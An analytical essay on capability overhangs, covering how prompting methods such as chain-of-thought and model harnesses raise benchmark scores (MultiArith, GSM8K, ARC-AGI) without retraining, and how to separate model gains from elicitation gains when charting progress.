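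The researchers also tested why the reasoning helped, using the largest LaMDA model. If the reasoning only brought up relevant knowledge, it should have helped just as much when it came after the answer. But with the reasoning in that position, the model scored 6.1%, about the same as with no reasoning. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots before the answer, which gave it more computation but no content. The model evidently had to write down intermediate results and then use them. It could already do many of the single steps, but it could rarely combine them without writing them out.

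### One added sentence

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, used no demonstrations, which ruled out the possibility that eight worked solutions were teaching the model how to solve word problems. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its reasoning. Then they added that reasoning to the prompt, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and ran the model again to get a number.

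Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step," which contains no mathematics, raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on MultiArith from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, the same model went from 10.4% to 40.7%. With eight demonstrations that included reasoning, it scored 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. The sentence alone thus produced about four-fifths of the demonstrations' gain on each test.

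The wording mattered a great deal. On MultiArith, "First," scored 77.3%, almost as high as the original sentence, but "Let's think" reached only 57.5%. Someone who had tried only "Let's think" would have underestimated the overhang by a third. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly worse than adding nothing. The original sentence did not help on every kind of task, and accuracy fell with it from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, whose everyday questions mostly need general knowledge.

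### What the 2020 model could already do

These results come from text-davinci-002, whose training included data from as late as June 2021, so they are a poor guide to what unused abilities GPT-3 had when it appeared. Kojima and colleagues also tested the original models on MultiArith, and the results in their appendix are a better guide.

| Prompt | Original GPT-3, 6.7B | Original GPT-3, 175B | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
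|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.5% | 3.3% | 8.0% | 17.7% |
| Eight demonstrations, answers only | 4.0% | 8.1% | 14.0% | 33.7% |
| Question and added sentence | 2.3% | 19.0% | 47.8% | 78.7% |
| Eight demonstrations with reasoning | 6.3% | 44.3% | 36.8% | 93.0% |

The original GPT-3 solved 8.1% of the problems with the kind of demonstrations that Brown and colleagues used, and 44.3% when the same demonstrations included reasoning. If OpenAI's service still ran the 2020 weights in 2022, anyone with access to GPT-3 could have had the higher score from the start by writing different examples. This is a large overhang, though 44.3% is less than half of the 93.0% that the tuned model reached. The rest came from later training, and outsiders don't know enough about that training to say how much of it taught the model something new.

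The added sentence also helped the original model less, producing about 38% of the gain from the worked solutions, compared with 81% for text-davinci-002. Tuning may have made the model better at following a brief request. Or the worked solutions may have taught the original GPT-3 something about laying out a problem, in which case part of its gain would have come from learning from the prompt.

The added sentence did little for smaller models of the time. It raised the original 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 4.0% to 6.3% and slightly lowered the scores of GPT-2 and GPT-J. On this task, a better prompt revealed an ability that only the largest GPT-3 had. That supports the view that prompts elicit existing abilities and that greater size adds new ones. It does not show that the ability requires 175 billion parameters, given what PaLM could do with 8 and 62 billion.

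### Gains measured in computing power

A rise of 36 percentage points on one test is hard to compare with a rise of five on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains on a common scale by asking how much more training would have had the same effect:

```
compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C
```

C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that does equally well without the improvement.

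With reasoning in the prompt, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model solved 29.9% of GSM8K problems, while the 540-billion-parameter model solved 17.9% without it. Both had trained on 780 billion tokens, so their training computation was roughly proportional to their size. Adding reasoning to the prompt therefore improved the smaller model's score by at least as much as multiplying its training computation by about 9 (540/62).

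The same method gives a rough figure for GPT-3's overhang in 2020. With reasoning in its demonstrations, the original GPT-3 scored 44.3% on MultiArith, slightly more than the 42.2% that PaLM 540B scored with demonstrations that had no reasoning. PaLM had about three times as many parameters and 2.6 times as much training text, so training it took about eight times as much computation. On this one test, changing the prompt had about the same effect as an eightfold increase in training computation. But GPT-3 and PaLM differ in more than computation, so the figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

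Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues examined had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20, but many of them do more than draw out existing abilities. For example, a model that has learned to use a web browser can look up facts it didn't learn in training. Even the figure for few-shot prompting, more than 26 on SuperGLUE, is suspect. It comes from the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 with demonstrations beating the full GPT-3 without them. Every GPT-3 model scored zero on WiC without demonstrations, which alone lowered the average over SuperGLUE's eight tests by about six points. On two other tests, few-shot prompting had a gain of only about 2.

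Davidson and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their estimates. They ran no experiments of their own, and researchers tend to publish tests on which their techniques look good. A gain can also be large because extra training hardly helps on a test, rather than because the technique helps a lot. PaLM 540B was trained on too little text for its size, which makes the figure of 9 too high. When they repeated the estimate with newer models from Anthropic, asking for reasoning gave a gain of 1.2 to 2 on seven tests. On an eighth, AQuA, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which made the estimate meaningless. Most of these tests involved little mathematics, so the lower figures do not contradict the result on GSM8K, but the gain from a better prompt varies too much for a single number to describe it.

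### Abilities that ordinary prompts cannot reach

Better wording may not reveal everything a model can do. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied this in small diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They trained the models on images of large red, large blue and small red circles, each image paired with a list of numbers describing it. Then they asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen.

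They tried this at many points in each of five training runs. With ordinary prompts, some runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. The researchers also tried two less natural methods. One added the direction for "blue" to the model's internal representation of the request, and the other used a prompt that asked for a stronger blue than they wanted. Both worked in every run from about 6,000 steps.

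The added blue does not explain the success by itself, because the same methods failed earlier in training. The model also had to be able to combine small size with blue. To find out what changed later, the researchers took the part of the finished model that processes the prompt and put it into earlier versions. Ordinary prompts then worked in versions from about the time the other methods began to work. The later training seems mainly to have connected the prompt to an ability the model already had.

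After about 500,000 training steps, a model trained on photographs of faces could produce women with hats if researchers changed its internal activity, but ordinary prompts still did not produce them after two million steps.

Park and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can have an ability even when every ordinary prompt for it fails. They also suggest that generative models in general acquire hidden abilities suddenly, before ordinary prompts can elicit them. That claim goes well beyond their evidence, which comes only from image models and mostly from simple coloured shapes.

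### Whether the gap is closing

*We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that overhangs are large and underestimated. When GPT-3 came out, nobody knew about most of the abilities people have since found in it. Companies now put far more work into building the next model than into studying the ones they have, so current models should have many undiscovered abilities too. One critic asked for an example of a useful task that current models fail at but could do with better elicitation. The author replied that people will know much more about using these models in three years, even if nobody can name an example today. Chain-of-thought prompting fits that reply well, but the author could have given the same reply if there were nothing left to find.

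The opposing argument is that developers now do most of the eliciting themselves. In 2022 a user had to ask for step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning has since trained models to reason at length without being asked, so asking for it now adds little. A comment under the post argues that the overhang has therefore shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. As a rough limit on what remains, the commenter suggests assuming that a model could do messy, hard-to-score tasks as well as it does the tasks it trained on. Using far more computation on each answer might also bring forward abilities that would otherwise arrive 6 to 12 months later. These are informed guesses, made when GPT-5 was OpenAI's latest model.

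Some evidence from 2025 suggests that little ability remains for better prompting to reveal, at least in programming. Another commenter points out that Claude 4 Opus scored 67% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, with only a command line, compared with 74% in a better set-up. The commenter adds that METR, which evaluates models, worked hard to improve the software around them but gained little compared with waiting six months for developers to train them better.

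Other evidence suggests that a gap remains between what models can do and what prompting reveals. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training very few parameters in reasoning models recovered much of the benefit of full fine-tuning, even when the models could use more computation at inference. GPT-5.1 scored 4.7 points higher on CL-bench when it used notes it had written for itself. When Anthropic had Claude run a small shop, it attributed many of Claude's mistakes to a lack of careful prompts and suitable tools.

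The gains of 7 points on SWE-bench and 4.7 on CL-bench are far smaller than GPT-3's gain of 36 points on MultiArith. Overhangs have probably shrunk on tasks like mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and train models heavily. There is less reason to think they have shrunk on tasks that nobody has trained the models to do, such as running a shop.

### What a failed search can show

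A single success can prove that a model has an ability if the prompt doesn't give away the answer and luck is unlikely, but a failure shows only that the methods tried didn't work. GPT-3's score of 8.1% on MultiArith accurately measured how well it did with one kind of prompt.

When a search for an ability fails, that is some evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and that a thorough search would find it 90% of the time if it did. If the search fails, the chance falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If the search would find it only half the time, the chance falls only to 33%. But nobody knows how good a search is at finding abilities that nobody has seen. Researchers can hide known abilities in a model and count how many a search recovers, as they did with password-locked models, but abilities that arise naturally may be harder to find. A comment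 on the LessWrong post adds that present methods may work less well on more advanced models, in which case the overhang could grow without anyone noticing.

For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous abilities with the best elicitation available and treating the result as a lower bound. They also suggest a safety buffer, so that developers take precautions before a model reaches a level that would worry them. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts, and considered a danger threshold met if the model passed half of the tasks.

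## How a better way of asking can look like a jump in ability

Adding reasoning to the demonstrations raised GPT-3's score on MultiArith from 8.1% to 44.3%. On a chart of scores over time, a rise like that looks the same as one caused by a better model. New models and new ways of testing them often arrive together, so a single rise on the chart can have both causes.

### Counting a jump in years

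AI Impacts searched for trend breaks in the history of technology, from the length of bridges to the strength of chess programs. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure:

1. Pick something measurable and collect the best known result at each date.
2. For each new result, estimate how fast results had been improving until then, usually along a straight line or an exponential curve.
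3. Divide the new improvement by that rate to get the years of earlier progress it represents.
4. Subtract the years that actually passed.

Suppose a quantity had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years, but only five years passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

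The procedure needs at least two earlier results, because a single point can't show a trend. The researchers chose the trend by judgement, so they separately marked as "robust" any jump that clearly departed from a well-established trend. They didn't count a jump that made a century's worth of progress after a century without any, because it only caught up with the trend.

Of the 38 trends they examined, 12 had a robust jump of at least 100 years. They chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share among technologies in general is probably lower. Chess ratings between 1984 and 2018 had no jump of more than ten years.

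Scores on ARC-AGI-1 show how the method works and where it can mislead. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles from ARC Prize, an organisation that tests how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), wrote that scores took four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, which Chollet called a "step-function increase". At the earlier rate of 1.25 points a year, that gain of 70.7 points would have taken about 57 years. It took less than a year, so the jump is about 56 years.

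That figure is uncertain because it rests on two earlier results from one company's models, whereas AI Impacts would use the best result from any system. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles. Running the same system for longer, with 172 times as much computation, raised o3's score by 11.8 points to 87.5%. At the old rate, that gain would have taken more than nine years.

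### Splitting the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3

The GPT-3 study lets us separate some of these causes because it includes a model of about GPT-2's size and gives scores with and without demonstrations. The table compares three tests. In CoQA, the model answers a series of conversational questions about a passage, and the F1 score measures how much the words of its answers overlap with those of reference answers.

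| Test | GPT-2 1.5B | GPT-3 1.3B, none | GPT-3 1.3B, several | GPT-3 175B, none | GPT-3 175B, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (% correct) | 4.1 (with demonstrations) | 4.4 | 9.7 | 14.6 | 29.9 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 (with demonstrations) | 3.1 | 31.1 | 21.2 | 39.2 |
| CoQA (F1) | 55 (without) | 65.3 | 66.8 | 81.5 | 85.0 |

On CoQA, the simplest case, the score rose by 30 points. About 10 came from switching to a GPT-3 model of similar size, 16 from increasing the size to 175 billion parameters, and 3.5 from adding five demonstrations. The demonstrations may have added little because every CoQA prompt already contains the conversation's earlier questions and answers, which show the model what kind of answer to give.

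GPT-2's prompt for Natural Questions already included demonstrations. A GPT-3 model of similar size, also given demonstrations, scored 5.6 points higher, and the full GPT-3 scored 20.2 points above that. Size therefore accounts for nearly four-fifths of the gain between the published GPT-2 and GPT-3 scores.

But this split depends on the order in which we make the changes. The small GPT-3 model scores 4.4% without demonstrations. Adding demonstrations first gains 5.3 points, and increasing the size then gains 20.2. Increasing the size first gains 10.2 points, and adding demonstrations then gains 15.3. Neither order is the right one, because about ten of the points appear only when the model is large and also has demonstrations. Ratios depend less on the order. Either way, increasing the size multiplied the score by a little over three, and adding demonstrations multiplied it by about two.

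In French translation, prompting seems to matter more than model size, but part of the gain from demonstrations comes from the change in prompt format. With demonstrations, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 31.1, well above the 21.2 that the full GPT-3 scored without them. The small model without demonstrations scored 36 points below the large one with them. Demonstrations account for 18 to 28 of those points, depending on whether they are added before or after the increase in size. When the format stays the same, going from one demonstration to 64 adds about 5 points and the increase in size adds 7 or 8.

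Demonstrations explain little of the published rise in translation scores, from 11.5 for GPT-2 to 39.2 for GPT-3, because GPT-2 was given demonstrations too. A smaller GPT-3 model, about the size of GPT-2, already scored 19.6 of those 27.7 points higher than GPT-2, probably mainly because GPT-3 trained on more French.

The two studies differ in other ways that affect the gap between the models of similar size:

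- Radford and colleagues removed Wikipedia from GPT-2's training text, whereas GPT-3 went through English Wikipedia about 3.4 times. Brown and colleagues note that Natural Questions tests very detailed knowledge of Wikipedia.
- GPT-3 received 64 demonstrations on Natural Questions and translation. GPT-2's context window was 1,024 tokens, half as long as GPT-3's, so it had much less room for them.
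- For translation and CoQA, GPT-2 simply wrote the most likely token at each step. GPT-3 kept track of four candidate answers and chose among them, a method called beam search.

These differences don't affect the comparison between the two GPT-3 models, so the estimates for size are more reliable than those for everything else that changed.

Whether GPT-3 broke a trend depends on which results we count. AI Impacts collects the best known results, and by that rule GPT-3 set no record on Natural Questions, where a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters had already reached 36.6%, or on CoQA, where the best fine-tuned system scored 90.7. The jump appears only when we compare models that nobody had trained for the task. That comparison may still be more important, since one model that can do many tasks is more useful than a separate model for each, but there are too few earlier results to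 establish a clear trend.

### One curve for the models and one for their users

The confusion is easier to see if we plot usable and latent ability as separate curves. Usable ability is the best score anyone can get from the models available at a given time with the methods known then. Latent ability is the best score those models could reach with any method, including those discovered later. The gap between the two is the capability overhang. AI Impacts similarly lists both how much cotton a gin could clean under perfect laboratory conditions and how much its users actually cleaned in a day.

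Suppose that a new model appears every year and that in year 4 somebody discovers a much better way to prompt.

| Year | Latent ability | Usable ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 12 |
| 3 | 40 | 14 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 |

Usable ability had been rising by two points a year, then rose by 36 points in one year. At the earlier rate that would have taken 18 years, so the jump put usable ability 17 years ahead of the trend. Latent ability rose by ten points every year, with no jump. If somebody had found the method in year 3, usable ability would have gone from 14 to 40 immediately, with no new training.

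Researchers can later retest the old models with the new method and replace the low scores. The jump then disappears from the chart, even though people who used the models at the time experienced it.

However, retesting with a better method can make the gains from scale steeper rather than smoother. On MultiArith, going from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters only doubled the original GPT-3's score with ordinary demonstrations, but multiplied it by seven when the demonstrations included reasoning. Showing that an old test understated ability therefore does not show that the ability grew gradually.

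The corrected curve is also least reliable for the newest models, because people have had the least time to find good methods for them. If researchers keep improving the scores of older models, the latest progress may look slower than it is. In practice they often stop testing old models, so it may look faster than it is.

### What each curve implies about sudden progress

AI can still bring surprises when latent ability rises smoothly, because what people can do with a model, helpful or harmful, depends on usable ability. In the example, usable ability jumped while latent ability rose steadily. Such a jump can also spread faster than one from training, because a new prompt works at once on every copy of an existing model, while a new model takes time and computing power to build.

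Past discoveries about prompting also don't show that AI progress will generally be sudden. A better prompting method cannot raise usable ability above latent ability, so the jump can be no larger than the gap between them. In the example, the gap is zero after year 4, so the next improvement has to come from a better model. Better prompting could produce another jump only if the gap opened again.

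So the size of the current gap matters more than the number of past jumps caused by better prompting. METR's experience suggested that the gap may be fairly small in programming, but recent results on unfamiliar puzzle games suggest a much larger one there.

### The same models in two setups

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and scores higher for using fewer moves. People can solve all the games.

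A model cannot play the ARC-AGI-3 games without a harness, the software around it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the harness determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The provider adapter uses features that the model's developer designed for it. For GPT-6 Astra, the adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit in its context window.

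The table combines ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra with those that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported for three other models.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Scores in the two setups differ by 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48 for Gemini 4 Argon. More computation does not explain the gap, at least for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% in the standard harness for $26,000 and 99.9% in the other setup for about $19,000. The model seems to have lost useful reasoning between moves in the standard harness and had to redo much of it.

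The amount of reasoning testers requested also mattered far more in the standard harness. It moved GPT-6 Astra's score by 45 points there, from 17.5% to 62.7%, but by only about 3 points with the adapter, from 96.7% to 99.9%.

OpenAI had found the problem in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored higher when the company retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. Its usable ability jumped without new training. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol now solved all six. Its overall score reached 38.3%, according to The Decoder, above the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had in the official results.

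Better setups explain only part of the improvement, because scores also rose sharply in the official setup. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models, while GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because by the time of *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which reported a score of 1.5%, ARC Prize had rewritten its default prompt to invite models to carry information forward. But the rise is so large that the change of wording seems unlikely to account for most of it.

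Comparing an old model's standard score with a new model's adapted one can overstate the gain in ability. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's adapted score of 99.9%, almost 70 points above Opus 5's official 30.2%. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra was 32.5 points ahead of Opus 5, and the adapter added the other 37.2.

As with Natural Questions, how much credit the model gets depends on whether we change the model or the setup first. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running AI agents, reported that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness. If we accept that score and change the harness first, the new setup accounts for the whole advance. The comparison is weak because Strands Agents was testing its own product, and on 25 games rather than the 55 in ARC Prize's semi-private set. Both scores are also so close to 100% that a large difference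 between the models might not show. Still, the result suggests that Opus 5 may already have been capable of much of what looked new in GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%.

### What to hold fixed

Testing every model in the same way ensures that a change in the score comes from the model, which is why ARC Prize keeps its standard harness. But a fixed method suits some models better than others. Gemini 4 Argon was 12.9 points behind GPT-6 Astra in the standard harness, but only 2.4 points behind when each model had its own adapter.

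Fixed methods also go out of date, as answer-only demonstrations did for word problems. They can even make a new model seem more capable than it is relative to earlier ones. If developers start training models to do something the old prompt never requested, such as writing out their reasoning, scores may jump with the first of those models, even though earlier ones could have done the same if asked.

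Testing each model with its best known setup comes closer to measuring latent ability, but the result depends on how hard people have searched for that setup. Developers have much more reason to search when they are about to sell a model than when it is last year's, which tends to exaggerate progress. Trying many setups and reporting the highest score also favours lucky results, unless testers choose the setup using separate problems.

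A generous setup may do part of the task for the model. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For one maze game, the model built separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and does not compare them directly with the results of people, who had no such tools. If a method brings every model close to 100%, its scores can no longer show which model is better. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra in the standard harness but only 0.1 points higher with the adapter.

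The third remedy is to retest old models with new methods. This is the best way to separate the model's contribution to a jump from the method's, because it supplies the missing combination of old model and new method. The results can still be biased in either direction. Researchers usually develop a method on recent models, so it may suit older ones poorly. Some old models can't use it at all. For example, a prompt that filled GPT-3's context window would not fit in GPT-2's shorter one. A method developed while studying a particular test may also contain hints about that test, which would make an old model look more capable than it was. Retesting doesn't measure usable ability at the time, because nobody had the method then, and it is possible only while the old model is still available.

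For most purposes, it is best to test both the old and the new model with both the old and the new method, and to publish all four scores. Comparing the two models under the same method shows how far the model improved, and retesting the old model with the new method shows how much of the jump needed no new model. Publishing the date of each method would also let researchers plot the curve of usable ability separately from that of latent ability. ARC Prize has partly adopted this approach by deciding to report results from both harnesses. Chollet similarly told The Decoder's readers in July that he accepted different settings for different developers "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", though he acknowledged that this might make comparisons less equal.

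For ARC-AGI-3, the most useful additional result would be GPT-5.5's score with the settings that helped GPT-6 Astra. If the score stayed close to 0.43%, nearly all of the rise since GPT-5.5 would be due to the newer models, but if it reached 40%, a large part of the apparent leap would reflect an ability GPT-5.5 already had.
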